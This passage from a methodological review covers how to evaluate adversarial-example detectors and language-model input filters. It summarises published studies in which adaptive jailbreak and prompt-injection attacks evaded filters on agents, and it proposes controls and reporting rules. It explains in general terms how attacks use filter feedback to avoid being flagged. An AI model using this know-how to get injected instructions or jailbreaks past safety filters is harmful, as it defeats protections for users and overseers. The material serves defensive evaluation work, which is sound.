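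Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, reach a more favourable verdict on their own detector. It is meant to avoid false alarms on harmless series such as security camera stills, where Blacklight flagged 196 of 200 sequences. The detector's first phase looks for similar queries, using rounding that is coarser than Blacklight's and partly random. The second checks whether the model's scores for those queries are correlated over time, as they tend to be when each query depends on earlier answers. The detector raises an alarm only if both phases fire. It caught all 200 attack sequences and flagged none of the camera sequences.

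They argue that an adaptive attack would have to add so much noise to get past the first phase that the result would be useless as an adversarial example. Their experiment ran OARS versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary on 20 images from each of two datasets, with up to 50,000 queries. Neither attack succeeded, and OARS settled on about twice as much noise as it did against Blacklight.

I would put limited weight on those zeros, to judge by the experiment's own baseline.

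The same two attacks also scored 0% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached 82% and 98% with a few thousand queries. Because the attacks failed there against a detector known to be breakable, their failure against a new one is only weak evidence that it is robust. On ImageNet the attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of images, so their 0% scores against the new detector are stronger evidence, but zero successes in 20 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

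Two further details weaken the result. Lee and colleagues note that the random rounding caused OARS to choose a noise level too low to evade detection, so the search may have stopped before reaching a level that works. They also attacked only the first phase. The second phase can only cancel alarms, so the complete system catches no more than the first phase alone.

The claim about noise rests on argument alone. No attack on the first phase succeeded, so they had no finished adversarial example whose distortion they could measure. The argument also relies on the assumption that noise in the queries must remain in the final image. Li and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2020, when they found that changing each query enough to avoid any matching hashes used up the budget after 23 queries. But Ali and colleagues point out that the budget applies only to the final image, so the attacker can submit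 anything before that.

The linear readout from the binarization example shows why the difference matters. Its score measures how well an image's changes agree with a planted pattern of pluses and minuses. Suppose the attacker sees the exact score and adds fresh Gaussian noise of size σ to all 3,072 values in each of $m$ queries. For each value, the NES-style average has a signal proportional to σ/3072 and a random error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{3072\,m}$. Their ratio is

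$$\frac{\sigma/3072}{\sigma/\sqrt{3072\,m}}=\sqrt{\frac{m}{3072}},$$

which doesn't depend on σ. After 3,072 queries the attacker has the right direction for about 84% of the values, enough to cross the cut-off at κ = 0.5. The final image changes each value by only 8/255, however noisy the queries were.

Real networks aren't linear, and heavy noise makes their outputs less informative, so Lee and colleagues could be right about their own detector. DazzlePatch shows that their claim doesn't hold for stateful detectors in general, since it replaced about half the pixels in every query and still produced final images within 0.05. The first phase of Lee and colleagues' detector compares small windows, partly to catch attackers who change only the background, but they didn't test it against DazzlePatch.

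An experiment that could settle the question would attack both phases together and limit the distortion of only the final image. It would first confirm that the attack code breaks Blacklight on CIFAR-10. It would then try a range of fixed noise levels, instead of relying on OARS to find one, and record the noise in the queries separately from the distortion of the final image. Zero successes on 200 images would put the true success rate below about 1.5%.

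### What the control tests become

An evaluator learns very little about most stateful detectors by reversing the attack's goal so that it tries to be flagged. Ordinary query attacks set off Blacklight almost every time, so an attack that ignores the detector can easily reach that goal. For these detectors, the test is informative only when the attack has to avoid being flagged. GWAD is an exception because it hardly ever flagged the ordinary Square attack.

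A more useful check is to change the detector's threshold and see whether the attack's queries change too, since they shouldn't if the attack ignores the detector. Feng and colleagues did this with Blacklight at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the OARS queries moved farther apart as the detector became stricter.

The regular test needs a new kind of planted example. When the store is empty, a stateful detector accepts any image, so an unflagged adversarial example is trivial to plant. The hard part is finding it through queries that the detector accepts. The tester therefore has to plant a route, meaning a series of accepted queries whose answers lead to the example. One way to do this, which is a suggestion and not an established test, is as follows:

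1. Build the two-class classifier with a planted adversarial example. Blacklight, PIHA and AdvQDet compare only inputs, so they can stay as they are.
2. Find a noise level at which the detector accepts nearly all queries.
3. Give that level to a simple reference attack, and confirm that it finds an adversarial example within the budget and the query limit. The detector must also accept the final image.
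4. Empty the store and run the attack under test without telling it the noise level.

If the reference attack fails, the tester can loosen the detector's threshold until the attack succeeds. If the attack under test still fails at that threshold, its failure against the real system is not evidence that the system is robust.

### Budgets to report together

An attack's success rate against a stateful detector depends on several limits, and a defence can look strong because the evaluator set one of them low.

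| Limit | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Queries | On CIFAR-10, NES needs about 900 without a defence and 1,540 with OARS against Blacklight |
| Accounts | Attacks on the account-banning detector succeeded 98–100% of the time, using 2 to 21 accounts |
| Time | By pausing until the store is emptied each day, HopSkipJump beat Blacklight with 1,125 queries, but over about three years |
| Distortion of the final input | DazzlePatch's success against AdvQDet rose from 39% to 75.5% as the budget went from 0.05 to 0.09, with 12 more runs |
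| False positive rate | A stricter Blacklight threshold more than quadrupled it |

Feng and colleagues put the price of queries at $1 to $1.50 per thousand on commercial platforms, so OARS added less than a dollar to the cost of the NES attack and about $18 to the cost of the most expensive one. Distortion can limit an attacker more than the cost of queries does. In a trial on text, their approach beat Blacklight 78% of the time, but it changed a fifth of the words on average, which a reader would probably notice.

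The evaluator also has to state what the system does after it flags a query. If it only rejects the query, an attack can succeed despite hundreds of flags, as the ordinary Square attack did against QPA. If it also closes the attacker's account, the same attack might run out of accounts before it succeeds. Joint success should therefore be judged over the whole run, and an attack should count only if it also stays within the stated limits on queries, accounts and time.

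## Filters on the inputs of language models

Many chatbots and AI agents have a filter that checks incoming text and blocks whatever it flags. These filters look for two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model help with something harmful that it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in an email, web page or other document, hoping that someone else's agent will read and follow them.

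*Send a SCOUT First* (2026) lists several kinds of filter, including rules about wording, trained classifiers, probes of the model's internal activity, and language models used to judge the text. Each is a detector, and the language model it protects takes the place of the image classifier. A joint success is a text that makes the protected model do what the attacker wants without the filter flagging it.

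### What changes with text

An image attack has a budget such as 8/255, small enough that a picture of a truck still looks like a truck. Text has no agreed equivalent, because one extra word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a complete rewrite can preserve it. Evaluators usually let the attacker write anything in the part of the input that an outsider could control, and limit the number of queries or tokens (words or pieces of words) instead. Tramèr's way of checking a detector's claim against the best classifiers doesn't work for text, because it depends on halving the budget.

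Whether a text is an attack also depends on who wrote it. "Forward this invoice to accounts" is an ordinary request if the user wrote it, but an attack if a stranger hid it in a web page. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates fifteen filters, only one of which can take the user's request as input. The study left out two other filters because they flagged every harmless passage from README files, the documents that introduce software projects.

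Text is also harder to search than images. PGD can change a pixel by 2/255, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker can use the gradient only to choose which replacements to try. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call such gradient-based attacks unreliable and generally recommend working on the text directly.

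Evaluators often use another model to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. The judge's mistakes matter more when an attack makes many attempts and keeps the first success. If the judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless replies harmful, and its errors are independent, an attack that gets 800 harmless replies has a 99.97% chance of at least one false success. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 55%. Nasr and colleagues saw one of their attacks reach high scores without really succeeding, and they checked all their attacks by hand for this problem. Prompt injection is easier to judge, because the evaluator can often check whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

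People are also much better at fooling these filters than image classifiers, because they can rephrase a sentence but can't adjust 3,072 pixel values by hand.

### Eight defences, about 700 GPU-hours

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences, three of which were filters. One filter is a classifier trained to recognise injections, another is a language model that answers yes or no, and the third flags text with high perplexity, which is text that a language model rates as improbable.

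The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the agent reads a tool's output that contains the attacker's instruction. Half the instructions cause direct harm, and half steal data. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence. For the first two filters, the attack optimised a short string to control the agent and to get a "harmless" verdict from the filter, with equal weight on each goal. Each string took about 30 minutes on one A100 data-centre chip, which comes to roughly 700 hours for eight defences on one agent and six on another.

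The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both agents. The trained classifier flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other. The yes-or-no filter flagged 34% and 72% of the originals on the two agents. Zhan and colleagues report that detection fell to nearly zero in most cases.

They rebuilt the defences for these agents, so their baseline is the original attack's success rate against the rebuilt versions, not a rate from the papers that proposed the defences. This baseline can mislead because, even with no defence, the original injections controlled the second agent only 9% of the time. Much of the rise to over 50% must therefore come from better control of the agent, not from evading filters.

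The perplexity filter allows a fairer comparison. Strings optimised against the agent alone succeeded 24% and 22% of the time on the two agents, while strings adapted to the filter succeeded 76% and 61% of the time. The two sets of strings came from different algorithms, so adapting to the filter may not explain the whole gap.

The 50% figure also comes from only one benchmark. On AgentDojo, where the agent reads much longer texts, the attack on the yes-or-no filter succeeded in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 59%. Zhan and colleagues didn't measure how often the filters flagged harmless text, so their results can't show which filter offers the best trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

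### Twelve defences, 800 queries and 500 people

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences. Three change the prompt, three retrain the model, four are filters, and two use a hidden signal to detect injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Against Meta SecAlign, a model retrained to resist injections, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The paper on Data Sentinel, one of the two hidden-signal defences, had reported that the defence missed almost no attacks, but the new attack got past it in every case.

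To attack the filters, a language model proposed new texts after reading earlier attempts, the agent's responses, and the filter's verdict and confidence score. The attack was detector-aware because the model used the filter's output. The attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

The table gives results for the four filters and for MELON, which runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template and is the closest to an ordinary published test. All columns except the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

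| Filter | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% |

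The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even with no filter, so an evaluator who used only that attack would have found nothing wrong with any of these systems.

PIGuard resisted the attack best, but both it and Protect AI cut the share of user tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. The attack therefore beat both filters at settings that were already too strict for most uses. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their remaining protection at an acceptable false positive rate. Protect AI's figures aren't quite comparable with the others, because they leave out attacks that the filter made impossible by deleting the data the attacker wanted to steal.

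Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search attack succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search attack ran once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

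These percentages count scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded. The share of individual attempts that succeed can be far lower. With MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of the participants' submissions worked, compared with 11.1% without it. Such a low success rate is a real obstacle for an attacker who gets one try at a stranger's inbox, but it matters much less if the attacker can practise on a copy of the system first.

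### Tests and apparent successes in 2026

*AutoDojo* (2026) also concludes that fixed tests underestimate how vulnerable these defences are, but such tests remain common. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) states that its attacker gets no feedback from the filter and doesn't adapt to it.

An attack described as adaptive may be adapted to something other than the detector. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) replaces some failed attacks with stronger versions adapted to the language model's behaviour, but the attacker never receives the detector's scores, so these attacks are oblivious to the detector. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests sixteen models as detectors on 18,350 web pages, but its adaptive attacks target seven agents rather than the detectors.

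*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, July 2026) tested a filter made of several independent detectors, and the defence appears to have held. An adaptive attack reduced the number of inputs that one detector caught from 20 to none, but the full filter still caught all 20. Without its trained classifier, the filter caught 14.

But the attacker had adapted those inputs to only one detector in the combination. The test is useful because it shows that the other detectors catch inputs the first one misses, but it doesn't show what would happen if the attacker used the whole combination's verdict. In a separate test on another of the detectors, an attacker who knew its scoring rules cut detection from 19 of 20 inputs to none. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters.

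The evaluation excluded agents that plan their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Planning first is the strongest example of a defence that withstands attack, but it isn't a filter, and it suits fewer tasks.

### A detector that ranked well and caught nothing

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, propose a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It reads the language model's internal activity at the end of its response and converts it into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time. The detector groups about 200,000 safe examples into clusters. It then scores a new input by its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only a set $M$ of features that are often active in safe examples:

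$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j(x) - \mu_j|.$$

Here $z_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $\mu_j$ is its average in the cluster.

The detector's AUC on LLaMA3-8B was 0.937. Chen and colleagues then ran an existing jailbreak attack that optimises only to stop the model from refusing and never uses the detector's score. The attack succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests, and the detector flagged none of the 50. On a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, the attack succeeded on 47 of 50, and the detector again flagged none.

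A high AUC is compatible with this result because AUC measures ranking on a fixed set of examples, while an attacker only needs inputs that score below one threshold. Even before the attack, the detector caught only 46% of the unsafe examples in the LLaMA3-8B test set at a threshold that gave 5% false positives. If the attack's inputs had resembled that set, a detector at that threshold would still have caught about 23 of the 50, so the attack evidently produced inputs unlike those in the test set.

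Differences in scores between clusters may have let the jailbreaks through. On LLaMA3-8B, Chen and colleagues examined 98 clusters with at least ten safe examples each. In 71 of them, the threshold for 5% false positives was higher than every safe score, so an input could score as more unusual than any safe example in its cluster and still pass. In seven others, the same threshold flagged more than half of the safe examples. Chen and colleagues don't report which clusters the jailbreaks fell into.

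A stricter threshold would flag more harmless inputs, and the 5% threshold already flagged 16% of those from unfamiliar sources on LLaMA3-8B and 92% on Qwen2-1.5B. Adjusting the scores for each cluster with a small labelled sample lowered these rates to 1.5% and 0.2%, but the jailbreak experiment used the detector without this adjustment.

Chen and colleagues say that an attacker who used the detector would do at least as well. They don't claim robustness to such attackers, only detection of new unsafe inputs that are "non-adaptive". That limit is fair, but it excludes even some attackers who don't know that the detector exists, because the jailbreak was adapted to the language model and not to the detector. Their test set included jailbreaks from eight methods, some of which also optimise against the model, so good results on several oblivious attacks didn't carry over to this one.

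Because the attack succeeded, this experiment needs no control test. Controls matter when an attack on a filter fails.

### Positive controls for text attacks

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, published a positive control for text attacks that did not involve a filter. They first ran two existing attacks that could change up to 30 tokens. In the easier of two settings, the better attack produced a chosen toxic phrase 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no safety training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, which has some.

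The attacks still failed to find a working prompt in cases where brute force had shown that one existed. The 8% result, which had seemed to show that the training worked, was therefore no evidence that Vicuna was robust. This control uses examples that already exist, so it needs no modified model, but it works only where brute force can find an example.

An easier control is to run the attack with the filter switched off. In Nasr and colleagues' results for GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no filter and 56% with the Model Armor filter. The attack failed in 44% of scenarios with the filter, but it would probably have failed in about 25% without it. The filter can account for only the difference of 19 percentage points, and a better attack might reduce that difference.

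MELON gives a rough measure of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time when the attacker had the paper and the code.

Reversing the goal is easier for text filters than for image detectors, because it is often easy to find attacks that work and get flagged. The evaluator sets the filter to record its verdicts without blocking anything, reverses the filter's score in the attack's feedback, and counts the texts that both control the agent and raise a flag. The RedHerring attack also triggers alarms, but it keeps the classifier's answer correct. As in the tests on images, if the attack's scores on the two goals add up to more than 100%, this suggests that the attack uses the filter.

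### A sketch of a planted-example test

There seems to be no published test that plants an example for a language model and a filter together. Hiding a secret phrase that makes the model obey wouldn't work. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible phrases of 20 tokens, and a wrong guess would give the attack no hint. The following untested sketch adapts the binarization test instead:

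1. Take a harmless document and mark a gap of 20 tokens that the attacker may fill.
2. Have a language model write several hundred fillings, and record the filter's verdict and the target model's internal features for each.
3. Plant one filling that the filter flags and one that it doesn't. Train a two-class readout on the features to put these two in class 1 and the rest in class 0.
4. Run the attack twice with the same query limit, once to find an unflagged class 1 text and once to find a flagged one.
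5. Give random fillings from the same language model the same number of queries, to measure how easy the test is.

The test's main weakness is that its two classes have no meaning. Nasr and colleagues' search attack uses the agent's replies to choose its next attempt, but a two-class readout produces only a score, so a good attack might fail the test because it lacks its best source of information. The fillings also have to read naturally, or a perplexity filter will flag nearly all of them. Finally, the 20-token gap is arbitrary because there is no agreed way to measure distance between texts, and an attack that passes may still do poorly on a whole email.

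Human attackers couldn't make sense of such a test. Instead, the organisers of a competition could include a filter that they themselves have already beaten, without telling participants which one it is. If no participant beats it, their failure against the other filters is little evidence that those filters are robust. Nasr and colleagues' competition used a simpler control, in which each scenario also appeared without a defence.

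## Reporting an evaluation and reviewing someone else's

Most readers can judge an attack on a detector only from the paper that describes it. The controls in the previous sections help them only if the evaluator reports the results in enough detail to show the attack's objective.

### What to report

A report on a detector should contain:

- the terms of the claim: the budget, the attacker's goal and knowledge, the threshold with its false positive rate, and what the system does with flagged inputs
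- the exact objective of each attack, including the detector's term, its weight, and any component whose gradient the attack skipped or approximated
- the scores on the regular and inverted tests, with κ, the random attack success rate, and an oblivious attack's scores at the same settings
- joint success at the stated false positive rate, as a share of all starting inputs (or SR@N for targeted attacks)
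- the share of inputs on which at least one of the attacks succeeded
- the search effort: steps, restarts, weights tried and candidates checked, including for attacks that failed
- the code with exact software versions, the trained models and the attacked inputs

The report should include failed attacks because they show what the evaluator has ruled out. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers on broken defences usually present only the final attack, so readers don't learn how it was found. The report should also include the attacked inputs, so that readers can check the distances and the detector's decisions without rerunning the attack.

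**All the numbers in the two example tables below are invented.** The tables describe an imaginary detector tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack.

| Item | Specimen entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Robust accuracy against untargeted attacks within 8/255 (L∞); the attacker knows the whole system; the system rejects flagged images |
| Threshold | Flags 5.0% of 5,000 ordinary images; set before the attacks |
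| Main attack's objective | Classifier's margin + λ × detector's score, for λ = 0.1, 1 and 10, with exact gradients |
| Main attack's effort | 200 steps × 10 restarts × 3 weights = 6,000 steps per image |
| Regular test, κ = 0.999 | Main attack 98%, oblivious PGD 91%, random search 3% |
| Inverted test, κ = 0.999 | Main attack 96%, oblivious PGD 6%, random search 2% |
| Unlimited budget | 100% joint success |
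| Released | Code, software versions, models, attacked images |

| Attack (invented results) | Fools the classifier | Fools the classifier and goes unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious PGD | 100% | 14% |
| Main attack (weighted loss) | 97% | 41% |
| Orthogonal descent | 95% | 38% |
| Feature matching | 88% | 33% |
| At least one of the four | 100% | 52% |

Oblivious PGD scores only 6% on the inverted test, so the main attack's 96% is good evidence that it uses the detector. The rise in joint success from 14% to 41% shows that using the detector also helps against the real defence. The last row gives a robust accuracy of 48%, whereas averaging the four attacks' joint success would have given 68.5%.

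### Common faults and how they look on the page

An evaluation can include many attacks and still lack a strong one. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, re-tested PAD-SMA, a defence for Android malware detectors that represent each app as a list of zeros and ones. Its accuracy had stayed above 83% against fifteen gradient attacks that could make any number of changes. Their attack, designed for binary features, succeeded 95% of the time without a limit on changes and 36% of the time when it changed fewer than ten features.

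Older attacks are weak partly because they search among fractional values and then round the result to zeros and ones, which can undo the attack. On an undefended network, a better rounding rule alone raised one attack's success rate from 49% to 100%. An evaluation may have this fault if it uses attacks borrowed from another kind of data, runs them for only a few steps, or keeps the same settings for every defence.

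A paper may call an attack "adaptive" when the evaluator only reran a known attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that papers commonly reuse an attack that broke an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. A reader can check for this by looking for the detector in the attack's printed objective. If the detector isn't there, and the paper gives no other reason why the attack should evade it (as there was for feature matching), the attack is probably oblivious.

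When comparing detectors, an evaluator sometimes attacks one system and reuses the same inputs against the others. The results for the others then come from transferred examples, even if they appear under the heading "white-box". When all the detectors protect the same classifier, one sign of this reuse is that the classifier's accuracy under attack is identical in every row of the table. In *GraphRectify*, that accuracy ranges from 9.0% to 14.1% across five versions of the detector, which is consistent with the paper's account of attacking each version separately.

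Replaying attacks optimised against one defence on others is acceptable if the paper discloses it. *RATION* (2026), which proposes an access-control system for AI agents, optimised two attacks against its own defence, with up to 200 agent runs per task, and replayed them against the competing defences. It states that the competitors may be more vulnerable than it measured. That bias favours the competitors, so it can't explain any advantage *RATION*'s defence shows over them. A third attack, written by hand with the defence in mind, succeeded less often than the benchmark's ready-made attacks. An evaluator should count a defence as failing on a task if either a tailored attack or a ready-made one succeeds.

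Some papers argue that a detector would resist an attack without running the attack. The typical sign is a sentence about what an attacker "would have to" do, with no success rate. A recent example is Lee and colleagues' argument that evading their stateful detector takes too much noise. Such an argument may be right, but a paper should present it as a hypothesis rather than a result.

### Counting the worst attack on each input

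A detection rate averaged over attacks doesn't show how many inputs an attacker could get past the detector. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the images from each of three attacks, for an average of 80%. An attacker who can choose the attack for each image succeeds on 20% of images if all three attacks evade the detector on the same images, but on 60% if the images that evade it don't overlap between attacks.

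Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter rule in *MEAD*. They run many attacks on each image and discard any output that doesn't fool the classifier. The detector gets credit for the image only if it flags every remaining output.

They ran the gradient attacks with four loss functions, because different losses produce different kinds of adversarial example. The usual cross-entropy loss tends to push an image well into a wrong class. The Gini impurity loss instead rewards leaving the classifier unsure, so the image stays near a boundary between classes. The other two measure how far the classifier's probabilities have moved from those for the original image.

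The table shows how many ordinary CIFAR-10 images each detector has to flag in order to catch 95% of attacks with L∞ budgets.

| Detector | What it examines | Cross-entropy loss only | All losses, MEAD rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | Statistics typical of natural images | 40% | 62% |
| KD-BU | Density of internal features, and uncertainty | 92% | 97% |
| LID | How distances to neighbouring examples grow | 57% | 91% |
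| Feature squeezing | Whether simplifying the image changes the answer | 60% | 81% |
| MagNet | How well a network trained on ordinary images can reproduce the image | 45% | 46% |

Counting every attack also changes the ranking. LID looks slightly better than feature squeezing when only attacks using the usual loss count, but it does clearly worse when all of them do. On MNIST, counting every attack made much less difference, raising the corresponding figures by at most nine percentage points.

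Feature squeezing also shows that averaging across losses can obscure a detector's weakness against one of them. Under L1 budgets, which limit the sum of all the changes, it had to flag about 25% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images for each of three losses and 68% for Gini impurity. The average is 36%, but the figure under the MEAD rule is 65%.

It may seem impossible for the worst case (65%) to look better than one of the attacks it includes (68%). The reason is that the two figures cover different images. If the Gini attack fails to fool the classifier on some image, that image drops out of the Gini result. It stays in the combined result if another attack did fool the classifier, and the detector gets credit if it flags that attack's output. Counting joint successes over all starting images avoids the problem, because adding an attack can then only raise the number of successes. (The printed formula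 for a correct detection is stricter than the text, and requires every attack to fool the classifier. Anyone implementing the rule should follow the text.)

Granese and colleagues take the worst case over attacks but average over budgets. Their L∞ budgets run from about 8/255 to half the pixel range. They found that detectors recognise larger changes more easily, so the averages probably overstate how well the detectors perform at 8/255. Under the budget check described earlier, that pattern also suggests a problem with the attacks.

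They also acknowledge that their attackers don't know about the detector, so all the attacks are oblivious. The rule works just as well with detector-aware attacks. The more attacks an evaluator runs, the more chances the detector has to miss one, so worst-case figures are comparable only between detectors that faced equally thorough attacks.

### Three detector papers from 2026

The table compares the main text of three recent papers with the reporting list. All three include direct attacks on their own detectors, which many earlier papers did not.

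| | *Learning to Verify* | *GraphRectify* | *GeoDetect* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks use the detector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prints the evaluation's objective | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the detector-aware attacks' success at a fixed false positive rate | Yes | No | No |
| Compares with an oblivious attack | No | No | Yes |
| Gives the worst case per image over all attacks | No | No | No |
| Reports a planted-example test | No | No | No |

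The missing tests don't count as evidence against the detectors. They leave open how much an attack's failures mean.

#### *Learning to Verify*

The detector in *Learning to Verify* is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train it to recover the right class from images that fool the classifier and challenge the verifier. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the class the classifier chose.

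The paper reports attack success for three training runs, confirms that every attacked image stayed within its perturbation budget, and attacks each competing detector using that detector's own score. The attacks fooled the classifier at least 96% of the time. For PGD on CIFAR-10, 57% of the attacks that fooled the classifier also evaded the detector, so the joint success rate was about 55–57%. At a 1% false positive rate, the verifier caught only 22% of the successful attacks.

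In an experiment that removed parts of the method, 53.80% of attacks got past the verifier with the full training, and 99.80% did without the detector-aware training. This is strong evidence that the training matters, but the 99.80% doesn't work as a positive control because it doesn't establish that the attack took the verifier into account. A verifier that starts as a copy of the classifier and never trains on attacks will probably make many of the same mistakes, so even an oblivious attack might have got close to 99.80%.

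The paper gives the objective for the attacks used in training, but not for those used in the evaluation. The training attack is optimized to make the verifier give the *true* class a low probability, whereas evading the detector requires the verifier to give the classifier's *wrong* class a high one. Suppose the classifier calls a cat a dog, and the verifier gives 5% to "cat", 5% to "dog" and 90% to "deer". The attack has achieved a low probability for the true class, but the system will probably reject the image. If the evaluation used the same term, an attack that instead raised the verifier's probability for the wrong class might get more images through. The released code should show which term the evaluation used.

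Three of the attacks had success rates between 57.1% and 57.5% on CIFAR-10. This agreement is reassuring if the attacks search in different ways, but it could also come from a shared objective. The paper doesn't report how many images at least one of the three succeeded on.

The results support the claim that the verifier does much better than four standard detectors against these attacks at 8/255. They don't support a broader claim of robustness, because the verifier did poorly against the L2 attack on CIFAR-10. The paper also reports that its activation signatures, which guide the choice of training examples, make detection slightly worse. Removing them lowered PGD's figure on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%.

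#### *GraphRectify*

*GraphRectify* adapts an existing detector to a new classifier. Many detectors need this because they read a classifier's internal features and stop working when someone replaces the classifier. The paper includes the full attack objective, which weights the classifier and the detector equally. Its main result is an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch.

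Breaking that average down by attack reveals an odd pattern.

| Attack | Steps | AUC, adapted detector | AUC, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 1 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 | 0.810 |
| Carlini–Wagner style | 40 | 0.885 | 0.835 |
| AutoPGD style | 100 | 0.912 | 0.877 |

The more steps an attack took, the better the adapted detector looked. An attacker with 100 steps can always stop after one, so longer attacks shouldn't do worse. One explanation is that the equal weights suit a single step but later make the attack use too much of its budget on the classifier.

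Another explanation is that many of the one-step images never fooled the classifier and so look ordinary. The classifier still got 9% of the attacked images right, averaged over the four attacks. If the three longer attacks fooled it every time, the one-step attack must have failed on 36% of images. Joint success would show which explanation is right, but the paper reports only AUC and accuracy for the detector.

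A reviewer should also ask how the attack computed its gradients. The adapted detector runs both the old and new classifiers on each image and uses the old one's features as a reference. The paper describes these reference features as "detached", which normally means that the software treats them as constants when it computes gradients. If they stayed detached during the evaluation, the attack's gradients left out how changes to the image affect these features. The comparison would then favour the adapted detector, because none of the versions that the paper compares it with has this extra branch.

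The effect may be small, because the detector limits how much the reference can change each feature. Rerunning the attack with gradients through both classifiers would answer the question.

The results support the claim that adapting a detector usually gives a higher AUC than training a new one when both face these attacks, and the paper claims little more than that. The results don't show how many attacks either detector would stop.

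#### *GeoDetect*

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report oblivious and detector-aware results side by side, which makes the large drops in AUC described earlier easy to see.

The paper also gives the false positive rate needed to catch 95% of oblivious attacks. The main table for detector-aware attacks omits this rate and covers only two of the four proposed scores, and only the task of matching images to text, not classification. An appendix covers a second detector-aware attack, selective gradient descent.

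The ordinary tests also give the defender an advantage. They use 80% of the attacked images to set the thresholds or train the detector and the remaining 20% to test it, so the detector is tested on the same attack that was used to fit it. Granese and colleagues designed their framework to avoid this. The results support the claim that these scores detect known oblivious attacks very well, but not the paper's broader claim of robustness.

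### Who should bear the burden of proof

The burden of proof falls on whoever claims robustness, because the claim covers every attack within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues accept that some techniques behind the defences they broke may have merit, but they think anyone who says so needs a strong adaptive evaluation to support the claim.

Another reason to place the burden on the defender is that the work is easier for someone who already has a working copy of the system and understands its design. Outsiders often can't run it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers on defences with published code and could reproduce only 46, despite spending a few hours on many of the failures. The usual obstacles were outdated software and missing instructions.

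Outsiders also have little to gain from breaking a single defence. According to the same paper, researchers don't normally regard that as a contribution, so attack papers tend to report breaking around ten at once. If a defence counted as robust until someone broke it, many would keep that status only because nobody had tried.

The evidence required should still be proportionate to the claim. Researchers who claim only that their detector catches existing oblivious attacks don't need to run a tailored attack, provided they state this limit clearly. Some of the checks also take little computing time. Counting the images on which at least one attack succeeded needs no new runs, and an oblivious comparison needs one. The planted-example tests take more time.

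Language-model filters are the hardest to evaluate. Nasr and colleagues argue that a thorough evaluation should include human attackers, but few research groups can run a competition with hundreds of participants. A group that can't should say that it tested only automated attacks.

A reviewer who finds no control test can fairly call the evaluation inconclusive, but needs counterexamples to call the defence broken. Counterexamples are easy to check, even though they may be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues offered code or adversarial examples to the groups that built the thirteen defences they attacked. Twelve groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth didn't reply.

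### How well AI agents write attacks

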